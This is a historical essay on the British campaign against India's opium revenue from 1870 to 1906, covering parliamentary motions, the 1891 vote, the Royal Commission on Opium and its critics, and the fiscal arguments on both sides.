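Fowler was seconding a motion by Sir Wilfrid Lawson, a temperance campaigner, who wanted the House to condemn India's system of raising revenue from opium. Gladstone's Liberal government avoided a direct vote by moving the "previous question", which lets the House decide whether to vote on a motion at all. The government won by 150 to 46.

In 1874 a group of Quakers in London founded the Society for the Suppression of the Opium Trade. Pease, its president, came from a Quaker family with collieries, ironworks and railways in the north of England. The society recruited reform-minded members of Parliament, sent long memorials to ministers and circulated medical testimony about opium smoking. According to Richards, Methodists, Baptists, Presbyterians and Unitarians took up the cause enthusiastically, and their congregations sent petitions.

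Missionaries in China supplied much of the evidence against the trade, which was making their work harder. Lawson told the Commons that a crowd had driven one missionary out of a city in Honan, shouting that the British sold poison and then came to teach virtue.

In the society's first motion, in 1875, Mark Stewart, a Scottish MP, asked only that the Government of India withdraw gradually from growing and manufacturing opium. Pease, who seconded him, wanted to replace the Bengal monopoly with a pass duty like the one on Malwa opium, and then raise the duty until India could do without the money. The House rejected the motion by 94 to 57.

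Even this modest plan would have been expensive. Lord George Hamilton, the junior minister for India, said that about 42,500 chests of Bengal opium had earned £4.26 million net in 1872–73, or £100 a chest. Some 44,000 Malwa chests had earned £1.6 million less, or about £60 each. He estimated that a pass duty in Bengal would cut Bengal's opium revenue by a third. Earlier in the debate, Pease had quoted a calculation by Sir William Muir, by then India's Finance Member, that a duty of 700 rupees a chest on 83,000 chests would yield £8.5 million. The correct figure is £5.8 million, less than opium was already earning, so Hamilton was right that the more respectable method would raise less money.

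According to Richards, Pease moved the society's other four motions, in 1880, 1883, 1886 and 1889. His demands changed over time. Stafford Howard, the junior minister for India in 1886, reminded the House that Pease had first objected to Britain's insistence on sending opium to China against the wishes of its government. Pease had then called for the whole trade to end and offered British money to help India, and later asked Britain to treat China as an independent state in the talks over opium duties. In 1886 he wanted to ban poppy growing in British India, except for medicine, but did not propose changing the duty on Malwa opium.

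The 1886 motion never came to a vote, although Richards writes that the House soundly defeated all five motions. Hansard records that at eight in the evening a member pointed out that the House lacked the forty members it needed to do business, and it adjourned during a speech.

### "India cannot afford it"

Ministers of both parties defended the trade mainly on the grounds of revenue. Mountstuart Grant Duff, who answered Lawson for the India Office in 1870, said that opium supplied between a fifth and a sixth of India's net revenue. In 1881 the Government of India wrote that no new tax, spending cut or development of the country could make up for the loss of the Bengal opium revenue, and that India would be insolvent without it.

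This described a sudden loss fairly, but a gradual one would have been much easier to bear. Pease pointed out in 1886 that India had recently run a surplus of £2.8 million. The government had used it to abolish cotton and other import duties (£1.2 million), cut the salt tax (£1.4 million) and end a small charge on land. Together these measures came to 86 per cent of the £3.3 million that Bengal opium earned in 1884–85.

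Pease did not object to the salt cut, which helped the poor, but he said nobody in India had asked for the end of the cotton duties. A government that wanted to give up opium could have used such surpluses to do so in stages. By 1886 the chance had gone, because war in Burma and falling opium receipts had eliminated the surplus.

Howard had a better argument against banning poppy in British India alone. He said the ban would cost about £5 million a year. Growers in the princely states would plant more to fill the gap, and the extra pass duty would reduce the loss to about £2.2 million, but China would then receive as much opium as before. To cut the supply, Britain would have to stop the princes' opium too, and he put the cost of that, with compensation, at £11 million a year or more.

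The first part of this reasoning was sound. The £11 million looks inflated, even allowing for the provincial revenue it included from opium sold inside India. Net revenue from exports was only £5.8 million in 1884–85, and a former Burma magistrate named Mac Iver, who also opposed the motion, thought £1 million or £2 million would be enough to compensate the princes.

### "China will get opium anyway"

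Sir Richard Temple, a former Finance Member, told the Commons in 1886 that if India stopped growing poppy, China, Persia and Turkey would grow more. The evidence supported him. According to an 1869 letter that Pease himself quoted, the crop of Sichuan, in western China, had grown from 3,500 piculs (of about 133 pounds each) to 50,000, roughly as much as all the Malwa opium that left Bombay in a year. By 1886, according to Temple, China was by far the largest producer in Asia.

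But this argument also weakened the case for relying on the revenue. If Chinese growers were going to push Indian opium out of the market, India would have to replace the money whatever Parliament did. "It will give us up," Fowler said of the revenue in 1870. The Government of India admitted in 1881 that a considerable fall was quite likely. The prospect of Chinese competition weakened the campaigners' case too, as Hamilton pointed out. Sixteen missionaries had signed a statement that Chinese poppy might end the demand for foreign opium, and had then urged Britain to reduce Chinese smoking by cutting off the supply.

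Defenders of the trade also assumed that Britain would act alone. Stewart told the House in 1875 that Chinese officials had sent a note proposing that the two governments act together to prohibit the poppy. Sir Rutherford Alcock, the British minister in Peking, believed that the officials who made such proposals were largely sincere, and warned that they meant to drive out Indian opium with Chinese opium if Britain did nothing. Grant Duff thought the Chinese government could not stop its own growers, and he may have been right, since the poppy was spreading in western provinces where the court had less authority. But only a joint reduction would have met the objection that other opium would replace India's, and British ministers did not try it for another generation.

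### "Opium is no worse than drink"

As Finance Member, Samuel Laing had compared opium to the drink duties in Britain's own budget, and nearly every later defender of the trade did the same. In 1870 Gladstone told Lawson that Lawson had to show opium was different in kind from every other stimulant before asking Parliament to treat it differently. Howard used the society's own pamphlet of medical testimony. In its preface, the physician Sir James Risdon Bennett granted that heavy drinking did more harm than opium.

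Nobody had the statistics to settle how harmful opium smoking was. Missionaries and hospital doctors saw the worst cases. Grant Duff relied on travellers who had met many moderate smokers and on the opium examiner at the Benares agency, whose department made the drug. Hamilton quoted a British consul who had changed his mind after a river journey in western China, during which the boat's pilot and cook, the heaviest smokers aboard, worked extremely hard. It is quite likely that, as with drinkers, many smokers came to little harm and many others ruined themselves.

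Officials in India worried more about opium when it threatened their own subjects. The Bombay government advised the Government of India against allowing poppy growing in Sindh, on grounds of public morality, and said that an earlier trial in Gujarat had caused widespread corruption. Sir Charles Aitchison, the chief commissioner of British Burma, reported misery and ruin among Burmese smokers. Mac Iver said in the 1886 debate that every official in Burma had seen the same.

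The comparison with drink also failed to answer the campaigners' main complaint, the government's part in the business. Britain taxed whisky but did not own the distilleries. Sir George Campbell, a former Lieutenant-Governor of Bengal, replied that the monopoly was only another way of collecting a heavy tax. He said this let Britain "serve God and Mammon at the same time" by raising money and restraining smokers. Temple too said taxation checked consumption.

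A high price did discourage some smokers, but officials were not trying to reduce smoking. Their own records show that they planted more whenever they needed money. Sir Cecil Beadon, another former head of the Bengal government, had testified that poppy land was "limited according to the financial needs of the Government." In April 1869, when India was running a deficit, officials at Simla, the summer capital, telegraphed Bengal to urge it to extend the next season's crop as far as possible. Temple himself, then Finance Member, wrote a minute in favour of more planting. He said of the Chinese, "They had better have our good opium than their own indifferent opium." The area under poppy in Bengal more than doubled between 1848–49 and 1872–73.

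Howard called this charge absolutely unfounded in 1886. He pointed out that exports had fallen from 94,835 chests in 1879–80 to 75,391 in 1884–85, and gave the campaigners some of the credit for the fall. But market conditions probably did more than moral concern to reduce exports. The Government of India's letters from 1881 describe trouble keeping its growers and fear of Persian and Chinese competition, and its agents had recently tried and failed to extend the crop around Agra.

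### "China is free to refuse"

In 1870 Gladstone called the earlier wars with China "most discreditable", but said the conditions behind them had disappeared once the Chinese government wisely decided to admit and tax opium. Pease found this astonishing. China had made that decision after losing two wars. Thomas Wade, a British diplomat in Peking, had written in 1869 that Britain's gains in China were "extorted against the conscience of the nation" and protected only by fear of force.

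Not all Chinese officials had been hostile to the trade. Sir George Balfour, the first British consul at Shanghai, told the House in 1875 that two Chinese commissioners had offered in 1843 to let in any amount of opium for three million dollars. Balfour had also seized three British ships for dealing in opium inside his port. His superior censured him for doing work that belonged to the Chinese authorities, who showed no wish to do it. Balfour told the story to prove that the Chinese were indifferent, but it also shows that a British official could be censured for enforcing China's ban.

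Britain agreed to new terms for taxing opium in the Chefoo Convention of 1876 but took nine years to ratify them. Howard said that China got everything it asked for, because Britain had proposed a duty of 70 taels (a unit of silver) and gave way when China insisted on 80. Howard was right about the rate, but China was not free to refuse opium if it had to wait nine years for Britain's permission to tax it.

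The position changed in 1891, when Sir James Fergusson, a Foreign Office minister, told the Commons that Britain would not spend a pound on powder and shot, or risk one soldier's life, to make China take Indian opium. The next speaker welcomed this as an admission that Britain had repented of its old policy. From then on the government's defence was largely sound, though Fergusson's statement came half a century after the First Opium War.

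### "A ban would only breed smuggling"

Gladstone found a flaw in Lawson's motion, which condemned the revenue but did not propose to stop poppy growing. If the government merely gave up its monopoly and its duty, opium would become cheaper and the trade would expand. If the government banned Malwa opium from its territory instead, smugglers could earn the 600 rupees a chest that traders were then paying in duty. The Company's failure to keep Malwa opium from the coast before 1830 suggests that he was right to worry about smuggling.

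Temple added that officials would have to search field by field and almost cottage by cottage, since people would grow poppies in their back gardens. This was harder to reconcile with what officials said at other times. Growing without a licence was already a crime in Bengal, and Beadon had testified that there was "no illicit cultivation at all." He was surely exaggerating, but the government could not reasonably claim complete control of the crop when it defended the monopoly and helplessness when somebody proposed a ban. A ban would have been harder to enforce than the monopoly, because growers would have had no lawful buyer, but the government already had the staff and a law against unlicensed growing.

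To restrict sales in Burma, the government cut the number of opium shops from 67 in 1881 to 18 in 1884–85 and raised the price. Licensed sales fell by 23 per cent in four years, while revenue rose from 1.43 million rupees to 1.56 million. Smuggling increased, so total consumption must have fallen by less than licensed sales did. The commissioner still advised fighting the smugglers rather than reopening shops, arguing that more shops would increase temptation.

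### The vote of 10 April 1891

On Friday 10 April 1891 the Speaker put the formal question that he leave the chair so that the House could turn to government spending. Members could raise grievances at this point, and Pease moved an amendment to declare India's system of raising opium revenue "morally indefensible". He also urged the Indian government to stop licensing poppy growing and opium sales, except for medicine, and to stop Malwa opium from crossing British territory. He had left Malwa opium out of his demands in 1886, and Howard had shown the weakness of doing so.

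The debate lasted four hours. Pease argued that Britain appointed the Government of India and was therefore answerable for a trade it had encouraged for gain. He read out petitions from churches in Britain and from Chinese Christians. The Spectator reported that he put the cost to India at £3 million a year and that Fergusson showed it to be nearly twice as much. Temple told the House, "If China is poisoned by opium, she poisons herself." He defended the system as morally right and said he would give it up at any cost if he thought otherwise.

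Pease won by 160 votes to 130. A press cable in the New Zealand Herald's *The Opium Trade* reported thin attendance, and the 160 were less than a quarter of all members, but nearly twice as many members voted as in 1875. According to the Spectator's *The Vote Against the Opium Revenue*, a few of the 160 wanted an easy reputation for philanthropy, but most followed their consciences.

The vote replaced the formal question with Pease's text, but the House still had to vote on that text before it became a resolution. Fowler then proposed an addition. He said the House should take steps to repay the Indian government for what it would lose, because taxes already pressed hard on the people of India. Debate on this had hardly begun when the Speaker adjourned the House at one in the morning.

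Hansard records that on Monday the Speaker explained that the House had reached "no definite decision" on either proposal. The rules made it almost impossible to return to them, because on Mondays and Thursdays he would leave the chair without putting any question, and on Fridays other members' amendments came first. Only the government could find time for a final vote. W. H. Smith, who led the House for the Conservative government, would not promise that time and declined to send instructions to India based on an unfinished debate.

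### Who would pay

Fowler was Pease's relative and ally, and was not trying to wreck the campaign. He had long said that Britain should compensate India for its lost opium revenue. In 1870 Gladstone challenged Lawson to prove his sincerity by handing India that year's British surplus of about £6 million, and remarked that Fowler, at least, was willing.

Few others were willing to pay. Laing, by then in the Commons, said in 1875 that he had little respect for philanthropy at other people's expense, and asked whether the House would pay any of the cost. Mac Iver said more bluntly in 1886 that if the House wished to be virtuous, it should "be virtuous with its own money."

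This left the campaigners to choose between saying nothing about compensation, which let their opponents accuse them of making poor Indians pay for an English scruple, and offering it, which meant proposing a British tax. On the Monday after the vote, Pease accepted the principle of Fowler's addition, though not the exact words. James Maclean, the member for Oldham, at once asked whether ministers meant to place "this unjust and intolerable burden on the English taxpayer." Smith replied that the question now had an entirely new character.

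Sir John Swinburne, who seconded Pease in 1886, reminded the House that Parliament had once paid £20 million to rid the country of slavery. That was a single payment, whereas the opium revenue came in every year. At 3 per cent interest, £3 million a year for ever was worth about £100 million, five times the slavery payment. A grant that shrank over ten or fifteen years, while India found other income, would have cost far less, but no one in these debates worked out such a plan.

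The constitution made it easy for both members of Parliament and ministers to avoid dealing with the opium revenue. Gladstone explained in 1870 that when the Commons struck down a British tax, ministers had to find the money elsewhere because they depended on its confidence. India's finances, he said, belonged to a council that the House could not dismiss, and "the people of India are not your constituents." He was warning against careless resolutions, but the same arrangement let members condemn the revenue without having to replace it and let ministers treat the condemnation as an opinion.

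The Liberals returned to power in 1892, and in February 1893 a Conservative member asked when they would carry out the vote of 1891, which fourteen of the new ministers had supported. According to Hansard, George Russell, the junior minister for India, replied that the House had passed no resolution for immediate abolition. That June the Irish member Alfred Webb moved for a Royal Commission. His motion, printed in Hansard, started from the principle that the people of India should not bear the cost, and he wanted the commission to say what temporary help Britain would need to give. Gladstone persuaded the House to adopt different questions, which left out the British Treasury and included whether Indians would be willing to pay for prohibition themselves.

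## The Royal Commission on Opium, 1893–1895

In their motions of 30 June 1893, Webb treated the opium revenue as already condemned, while Gladstone asked whether to end it at all. The motions also differed on who should pay. Hansard prints both in full.

| Subject | Webb | Gladstone |
|---|---|---|
| Morality | Cited the 1891 vote that the revenue was "morally indefensible" | Cited "strong objections urged on moral grounds" |
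| Suppression | Took it as decided | Asked whether to ban all but medical opium in British India, and whether the ban could cover the princely states |
| Malwa opium | Repeated the 1891 call to stop its transit | Asked on what terms Britain could justly end its arrangements with the princes |
| Cost | Said the people of India ought not to bear it | Asked for the lost revenue, compensation and cost of enforcement |
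| Who would pay | Asked about savings in Indian spending, developing India's resources and temporary help from the British Exchequer | Asked whether Indians would bear all or part of the cost |
| Effects of the drug | No question | Asked about its moral and physical effects on Indians |
| Indian opinion | No question | Asked what Indians thought of non-medical use |
| Smaller reforms | No question | Asked whether to change the system short of a ban |
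| Effects in China | No question | No question |

Neither man asked about China, where most of the opium went. Richards explains that Webb thought the 1891 vote had settled the question of China. Gladstone denied that the House had settled anything, because it had never finished debating Robert Fowler's proposal to compensate India. Once Gladstone had reopened the question, leaving China out meant that the commissioners would judge an export trade mainly by the drug's effects on people in the exporting country.

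Gladstone also objected to the words "temporary assistance", which could mean either a loan or a gift. He recalled that ministers had first thought of lending slave-owners £15 million and ended up giving them £20 million. He expected the end of the opium revenue to cost about £4 million a year, plus £2 million in compensation. He reasonably wanted better figures before promising British money, but his own motion did not include the question of what Britain might contribute.

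The campaigners also disagreed about who should cover the lost revenue. Webb told the House that if there was no other way, the British must "put our hands in our pockets". Joseph Pease, who seconded him, believed India could cover the loss by spending less on its army and would need nothing from Britain.

The House rejected Webb's wording by 184 votes to 105 and adopted Gladstone's. Gibbon (2014), in *Opium, the British Empire and the Beginnings of an International Drugs Control*, says the anti-opium movement had around 240 supporters in the Commons after the 1892 election, so fewer than half of them voted for Webb's wording.

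Officials in India had thought for some time that an inquiry, if properly directed, would vindicate them. Before ministers appointed him to the Commission, Sir James Lyall, the retired governor of the Punjab, wrote to the Viceroy that the facts were already well known. He thought the object was to collect Indian opinion that would "carry sufficient weight to enable the question to be shelved."

### The commissioners and their witnesses

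Lord Brassey, a Liberal peer with little experience of India, chaired the nine-member commission. Lord Kimberley, the Secretary of State for India, described Brassey as "perhaps not a very strong man" but hard-working and impartial. Lyall and Arthur Fanshawe, the head of the Indian Post Office, came from the Indian administration. Henry Wilson, a radical Liberal member of Parliament, and Arthur Pease, Joseph's brother, came from the campaign against opium. The other British members were Robert Mowbray, a Conservative who had voted against Joseph Pease in 1891, and Sir William Roberts, an eminent physician who had apparently never expressed a view on opium.

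Lord Lansdowne, the Viceroy, chose the two Indian members. The Maharaja of Darbhanga, a great landowner in Bihar, was one of the Indian National Congress's most generous donors. But the acting head of the Bengal government had recommended him and assured Lansdowne that the Maharaja favoured keeping the opium revenue. Haridas Veharidas had been chief minister of Junagarh, a small princely state in Gujarat. According to Richards, Lansdowne picked him to represent the financial interests of the states that exported Malwa opium.

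Four of the nine commissioners were therefore likely to defend the revenue and two to attack it. The anti-opium campaigners did not complain about this balance at the time. After the first hearings, in London in September 1893, the journal of the Society for the Suppression of the Opium Trade called the Commission "fair-minded and impartial".

The Commission reassembled in Calcutta in November. Some members went on to Burma, and in January a special train took the whole group across northern India. They finished in Bombay on 22 February 1894, after holding public hearings on 70 of their 83 days in the country. They examined 723 witnesses and asked more than 28,000 questions, and the printed volumes run to about 2,500 pages.

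According to Richards, the largest group of witnesses was 161 doctors, 81 of whom worked for the government. There were also 133 British Indian officials and army officers, and 87 rulers or officials of princely states. Together with the 81 government doctors, they made up 301 people, or 42 per cent of all witnesses, who governed or had worked for a government. Only 100 witnesses were landowners, planters or tenant farmers. Nearly all the Indian witnesses were wealthy or prominent, because the commissioners sought out leaders of opinion.

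The Government of India found witnesses for its own side but refused to search for opponents of opium, because it considered that the anti-opium society's job. The society's secretary travelled with the Commission and recruited helpers among missionaries and temperance workers. Together they found 152 witnesses, about a fifth of the total, and the commissioners said they had turned none of them away.

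### The findings on harm

The commissioners concluded that opium did not cause "extensive moral or physical degradation" in India. They also thought it unworkable to ban only non-medical use. British India had only 1,800 hospitals and dispensaries under European supervision for more than 220 million people, so most Indians who took opium for pain or fever dosed themselves. Limiting sales to prescriptions would have left many of them without the drug.

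The commissioners relied mainly on a long memorandum by Roberts for evidence of the drug's effects. He found that the typical user was a middle-aged or older man who took a small pill twice a day and kept to roughly the same dose for life. Prisoners who suddenly lost their opium suffered badly for a few days to two weeks, but most recovered. Roberts thought ruinous excess was rare. He examined twenty soldiers at Ambala, ten of whom took opium, and could not tell which ones did.

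Some of his other evidence was weaker. A Calcutta doctor reported that 76 of 215 long-term users were over sixty, but a survey of living users cannot show how many others had died. The evidence on infants, whom many mothers dosed daily until the age of two or three, had the same problem. A doctor named Hendley examined 100 children brought in for vaccination at Jaipur and judged the 78 who took opium regularly to be as healthy as the rest, but any children killed by opium would not have been there. Hendley had also collected opinions from 55 people in Jaipur. Joseph Pease said in an 1895 speech, printed in Hansard, that they called the custom the principal cause of infant deaths in the city. The commissioners found it hard to believe that affectionate parents would have kept up a harmful practice for centuries.

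Politicians disagreed about how many doctors had opposed opium. Pease said that they had split evenly, 51 to 51, though his own breakdown allows for up to 61 in favour. Henry Fowler, who was Secretary of State for India by 1895, counted only 20 opponents among 146. His total is 15 short of the 161 doctors in Richards, so he had apparently left out the 15 medical missionaries, all of whom Pease described as hostile.

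Most of the doctors did not condemn the drug on either count. But Pease's figures show that half of the independent doctors opposed it, compared with a quarter of those in government service. Government doctors may have felt some pressure, or they may have seen different patients.

The commissioners were less tolerant of opium smoking, which they called a disreputable habit that few Indians practised. They recommended that the government stop licensing shops to make and sell opium prepared for smoking, but they opposed a law against the habit itself. Veharidas signed the report and added a statement asking for such a law. In a separate note, Darbhanga wanted opium sold in containers marked "poison", but he opposed a general ban because he expected it to make people drink more alcohol.

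### The findings on money and unrest

The commissioners found that India could not afford to lose the opium revenue and also pay for compensation and enforcement. They also thought it unjust to cut off Malwa opium without the princes' consent, which would require large payments if they gave it at all. Fowler later told the Commons that opium supplied, on average, 27 per cent of the revenue of the states concerned. He estimated that keeping their opium out of British territory would mean guarding at least 5,000 miles of frontier, when an older customs line half that length had needed 12,000 men.

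These were obstacles to an immediate ban, but a slow reduction was already under way. Joseph Pease had pointed out in 1893 that yearly opium revenue had fallen by about 34 million rupees, or 40 per cent, since 1880–81, while India's total revenue had grown by 140 million. The falling rupee used up much of that growth. Fowler put the yearly loss on exchange at 60 million rupees in 1887 and 150 million in 1895. Even so, India had lost much of its opium revenue without the insolvency its government had predicted in 1881.

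On the danger of unrest, the commissioners wrote that it would be "obviously imprudent" to make sweeping changes to people's habits without signs of popular approval. They believed that Indians would have made any widespread wish for suppression known during the tour. The Viceroy had encouraged such caution in a letter warning of serious political consequences if the Commission interfered with the system. The Commission received the letter two days after the Calcutta hearings opened.

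Outside the Commission, George Malleson, a military historian who had been in Calcutta during the 1857 revolt, predicted in 1894 that a ban would cause "a general uprising" too large for Britain to put down, in which every domestic servant would be a conspirator. Gibbon, who coined the phrase "opium mutiny" for this threat, considers the warning fairly typical of official thinking, but the commissioners used much milder language.

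Defenders of opium often said that Indian soldiers, particularly Sikhs, could not do without it, but there was little evidence for this. According to testimony that Pease read to the Commons, only eight or nine of the 240 Sikhs in the 10th Bengal Lancers took it all year round. The authorities had asked every Indian regiment how many of its men used opium, but John Ellis, a Liberal member who went through the published volumes, could not find the answers. In 1893 the government had itself made it a crime for ethnic Burmans to possess opium.

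The argument about Indian habits was also irrelevant to exports, because the government could have stopped selling opium to China without restricting its use in India. Growers and princes would still have lost income, which was a good reason to compensate them.

### The evidence from China

On exports the commissioners repeated the familiar argument that Chinese growers would replace Indian opium. They had nevertheless sent written questions to China and other parts of East Asia, and the answers were much worse for opium than the Indian testimony. Pease summarised the estimates of how many smokers suffered at least some injury:

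| Who answered | Smokers injured |
|---|---|
| Missionaries without medical training | 74% |
| Medical missionaries | 71% |
| British consuls | 58% |
| Official doctors | 55% |
| Other officials | 40% |
| The Sassoons, opium importers | 10% |

These were impressions, and the Sassoons had as much reason to give a low number as the missionaries had to give a high one. But the consuls and official doctors had no obvious motive to discredit a British trade. Mowbray, who defended the report in the Commons, conceded that the evidence heard in London, most of it about China, was much stronger than anything he heard in India.

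The Reverend Arnold Foster's *Report of the Royal Commission on Opium compared with the evidence* compared the commissioners' conclusions with the answers from China. The Archbishop of Canterbury and 147 others signed the preface. *An impeachment of the report of the Royal Commission on Opium*, a summary of the book, described some of the commissioners' main conclusions as "directly contrary to the evidence".

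### The decision in Bombay and Wilson's dissent

Brassey had considered replacing the Bengal monopoly with licensed private producers, which would have cost the government a lot of money. Lyall and Lansdowne argued against it. Lyall worried that Brassey would accept a compromise to help politicians who had made promises to their voters, so he pressed Brassey to settle the conclusions before the Commission left India.

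Richards uses Lyall's diary to reconstruct what followed. On 19 February 1894 Brassey produced draft resolutions that Lyall could not accept, and they argued. Before the final meeting, Lyall lobbied Mowbray and Arthur Pease. On the 22nd he carried his amendments after a "long and rather warm debate". The Commission rejected prohibition, opposed ending exports to China and left the arrangements for Malwa opium as they were. To the dismay of his fellow campaigners, Arthur Pease accepted all this with one reservation about exports from Bengal. Wilson was ill and missed the meeting.

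Eight commissioners signed the final report and submitted it on 16 April 1895. Wilson refused to sign and published a minute of dissent that severely censured the Government of India. He attached a memorandum on the conduct of the authorities and a protest about the treatment of the Indian commissioners. Wilson also had a personal grievance, because police at Gaya, in Bihar, had gone round asking whom he had met and what people had told him. The local revenue collector admitted to the Commission that he had spoken to the police superintendent after hearing that opponents of opium were looking for evidence in the district.

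The other commissioners complained in their report that Wilson had not shown them his views while they were drafting it. But in January 1895 Brassey had written to him that a long discussion would be unprofitable, and had announced that the Commission's joint work would end on the 26th. The others can hardly have been surprised by Wilson's views, since Mowbray himself said that Wilson had raised nearly all the critics' complaints with the Commission.

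### Whether the inquiry was fair

Most historians of the Commission distrust it. David Owen wrote in 1934 that it had rubber-stamped the existing system and given Parliament a rationale for the revenue. Kathleen Lodwick, in a 1996 book on missionaries and opium, denied that it was an impartial body seeking the truth. Paul Winther, whose argument Gibbon summarises, believes the report also protected opium sales inside India. In his view, the commissioners' statements about the drug's medical benefits, especially against malaria, excused a large increase in production for Indian consumers.

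Richards disagrees. He accepts that the India Office, the Viceroy and Lyall worked together to influence the result, but he argues that the commissioners followed their instructions and drew reasonable conclusions from what they heard. He thinks the campaigners misjudged India, because they exaggerated the harm opium did and ignored what Indians thought.

The critics' best evidence comes from the debate of 1895. Ellis told the Commons about Isan Chandra Roy, a doctor whom an official had invited to testify. After Roy sent in evidence against the existing system, he received a letter saying the government did not require him to attend. He went anyway and told the Commission what had happened. In Rajputana, a region of princely states, a Colonel Abbott sent out leading questions and brought his witnesses together a week early to interview them all. His superiors then told him to make the loss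 of revenue clearer.

Lansdowne had warned officials to avoid any appearance of tutoring witnesses, and Richards cites this warning in Lansdowne's favour. Abbott's preparations suggest that some officials paid it little attention. Fowler agreed in the debate with much of what Ellis had said about some of these cases, but pointed out that the Commission had investigated the charges and cleared the government. Richards quotes Ellis's general accusation but does not examine the cases behind it.

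However, the conclusions on opium eating do not seem to depend on them. The *British Medical Journal* published the views of a hundred doctors in India whom the chairman of a British Medical Association committee had questioned separately. Nearly all of them thought the habit did no physical or moral harm, and all thought alcohol was much worse. The journal favoured the opium system, but it had collected its answers without the government's help. Arthur Pease, who sat on the society's governing council, also signed the Commission's report, which counts in its favour.

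Winther's point about malaria is less convincing. Roberts reported that one of opium's components could check the fever, but he added that an effective dose of opium might poison anyone who was not already a heavy user. Gibbon shows that the commissioners relied mostly on Indians' belief in the remedy, whether or not it worked.

Indian opinion is the strongest part of Richards's case. Most Indian-owned newspapers opposed prohibition, as did most Congress leaders. T. N. Mukherji, an Indian official who had visited England, told the Commission that opium was "the poor man's solace". He said people suspected the campaigners of wanting to sell more whisky and rum in India. He also read out a passage in which he had urged the English to give up drink for opium.

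The commissioners asked whether Indians would be willing to pay for prohibition, and reported unanimous testimony that they would not. This does not show what Indians would have said if Britain had offered to pay, which was the possibility Webb had wanted to explore. Some Indians certainly opposed the trade. Dadabhai Naoroji, an Indian nationalist who sat in the Commons for a London constituency, had edited a pamphlet against opium forty years earlier and still called the traffic a curse. Even he considered it a minor matter beside India's poverty and asked for an inquiry into the whole administration.

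Richards goes too far in claiming that the government's position was consistent with that of most Indians, since the Commission heard few poor people. He is probably right that the witnesses believed what they said about moderate use. Owen's judgment still fits the findings on exports, because the commissioners defended a revenue that came mostly from China, though they had no instructions to study the harm there.

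### The debate of 24 May 1895

A month after Parliament received the report, Joseph Pease asked the Commons to declare again that the opium revenue was "morally indefensible". He and Ellis spent much of their time attacking the Commission. They complained that its secretaries were paid Indian officials and that Lyall and Fanshawe had bullied witnesses. Pease mocked the official hospitality, which had included a review of troops and a dance performance.

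Henry Fowler replied for the Liberal government. He had supported Pease's resolution in 1891, as Pease reminded the House in 1893, but now he called the same demand premature and impracticable. Members had received the report less than three weeks earlier, and the copies posted to India could not yet have arrived. Fowler admitted that he had not had time to read the evidence himself. He also told the campaigners to "go to India with clean hands", returning to the comparison with alcohol, which brought the British Treasury between £30 million and £40 million a year.

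In the last two minutes, Wilson asked whether the government would at least carry out the Commission's recommendations on smoking, but another member moved to end the debate before anyone answered. The House then voted 176 to 59 against the campaigners. Hansard prints these figures directly after the motion to end the debate, without identifying which question the vote settled. In 1891, Pease had won 160 votes for the campaigners' side.

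Medical opinion had moved against the campaigners too. *The Lancet*, which had once sympathised with them, called the report a "crushing blow to the anti-opium faddists". In November 1895 the Government of India accepted the Commission's advice to discourage opium smoking but refused to interfere with people who smoked in private. Its officials cited the report as their authority on opium for years, and the government's *Imperial Gazetteer* still quoted it in 1909.

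Campaigners such as Foster kept disputing the findings, but they could no longer make opium a pressing issue in Parliament. Richards writes that the report removed the question from British politics for fifteen years. Fifteen years is somewhat too long, since Britain agreed with China in 1907 to phase out the opium exports.

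## Why Britain agreed to end exports to China, 1895–1907

Parliament left the opium revenue alone for eleven years after the debate of 1895, and in that time the revenue shrank. John Morley, the Secretary of State for India in a new Liberal government, gave the Commons the figures on 30 May 1906 (Hansard, 1906). Opium had earned an average of £5 million a year in the fourteen years to 1894, and £3 million a year in the eleven years after that. Its share of India's revenue under the principal heads of the budget had fallen from 14 per cent in 1880 to 7 per cent by 1906.

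A member asked whether these sums were gross or net, and Morley replied that he could not draw a distinction and did not see the point of the question. They were probably net, since gross receipts in the 1880s came to more than £6 million even when converted at the low exchange rate of the 1890s.

Opium's share of revenue fell mostly because opium earned less. A 40 per cent fall in receipts would by itself have reduced the share from 14 per cent to about 9, and growth in other income accounted for the rest. This estimate is rough because it compares averages with single years. In his budget speech of March 1906, Edward Baker, the Finance Member of the Viceroy's council, called opium revenue uncertain and liable to violent swings, and said its dwindling importance was "a matter for lively satisfaction."

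Competition from Chinese growers probably explains much of the fall. According to Newman's *India and the Anglo-Chinese Opium Agreements, 1907–14* (1989), India exported an average of 82,827 chests a year in the 1870s. Between 1901 and 1905, about 51,000 chests a year went to China, and Morley said that another 16,000 chests of Bengal opium went elsewhere. Exports had therefore fallen by about a fifth and revenue by two-fifths, so the government was also making less on each chest. One would expect this if Chinese smokers could switch to local opium.

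The Government of India had already used its reduced stake in China to save money, persuading London in 1901 to end India's contribution of £12,000 a year to British diplomatic posts there. In a letter that Gibbon quotes, it argued that the opium trade did not give India a special concern in the treaty ports. It stood to save money by saying so, but an earlier Finance Member would probably not have signed such a letter.

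### How much a surplus could cover

According to Hansard, Morley told the Commons a week before the debate that he expected net opium receipts of £3,833,000 for the year and a budget surplus of £874,100. The receipts included revenue from excise opium, which Indians bought, so ending exports would not affect that part. In the debate, he put the year's opium revenue at £2,295,000 without explaining the difference, and said India would have to replace £3 million.

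| Loss to cover | Amount | Share the surplus would cover |
|---|---|---|
| All net opium receipts, with excise | £3,833,000 | 23% |
| Morley's round figure | £3,000,000 | 29% |
| Morley's lower figure for the year | £2,295,000 | 38% |

India could not have paid for an immediate end to the trade out of such a surplus, but a gradual end was much easier to afford. Spread over ten years, the loss of £3 million would have grown by £300,000 a year, so the same surplus, if it recurred each year, would have covered almost three years of cuts without a tax increase. If £3 million was 7 per cent of the principal revenues, the other 93 per cent came to about £40 million. Growth of three-quarters of one per cent a year in those other revenues would have replaced the whole loss, provided the government did not spend the growth on something else.

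Sir Henry Cotton, a retired Indian official and member of Parliament, said in a Commons debate that India had run large surpluses for five or six years and had spent them on extravagant administration, with no tax cuts until the last two years. He did not expect the Indian government to cut spending while the money kept coming in.

### The Liberal government and the resolution of 1906

The Liberals won the 1906 election by a landslide, and many of their candidates had made firm promises about opium. Morley's junior minister, John Ellis, had attacked the Royal Commission's methods in 1895. Sir Edward Grey, the Foreign Secretary, was happy to hand over the subject, and wrote to Morley in March that he would be delighted "if you will take Opium (this sounds bad)". The Cabinet let Morley decide the policy.

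Morley did not share his officials' respect for the Royal Commission. His private secretary, Sir Arthur Hirtzel, wrote in his diary two days before the debate that Morley thought the report "of no value" and practically the work of Indian officials. Sir Thomas Holderness, the revenue secretary at the India Office, held long interviews with Morley to bring him closer to the Government of India's view. Hirtzel thought the interviews had some effect.

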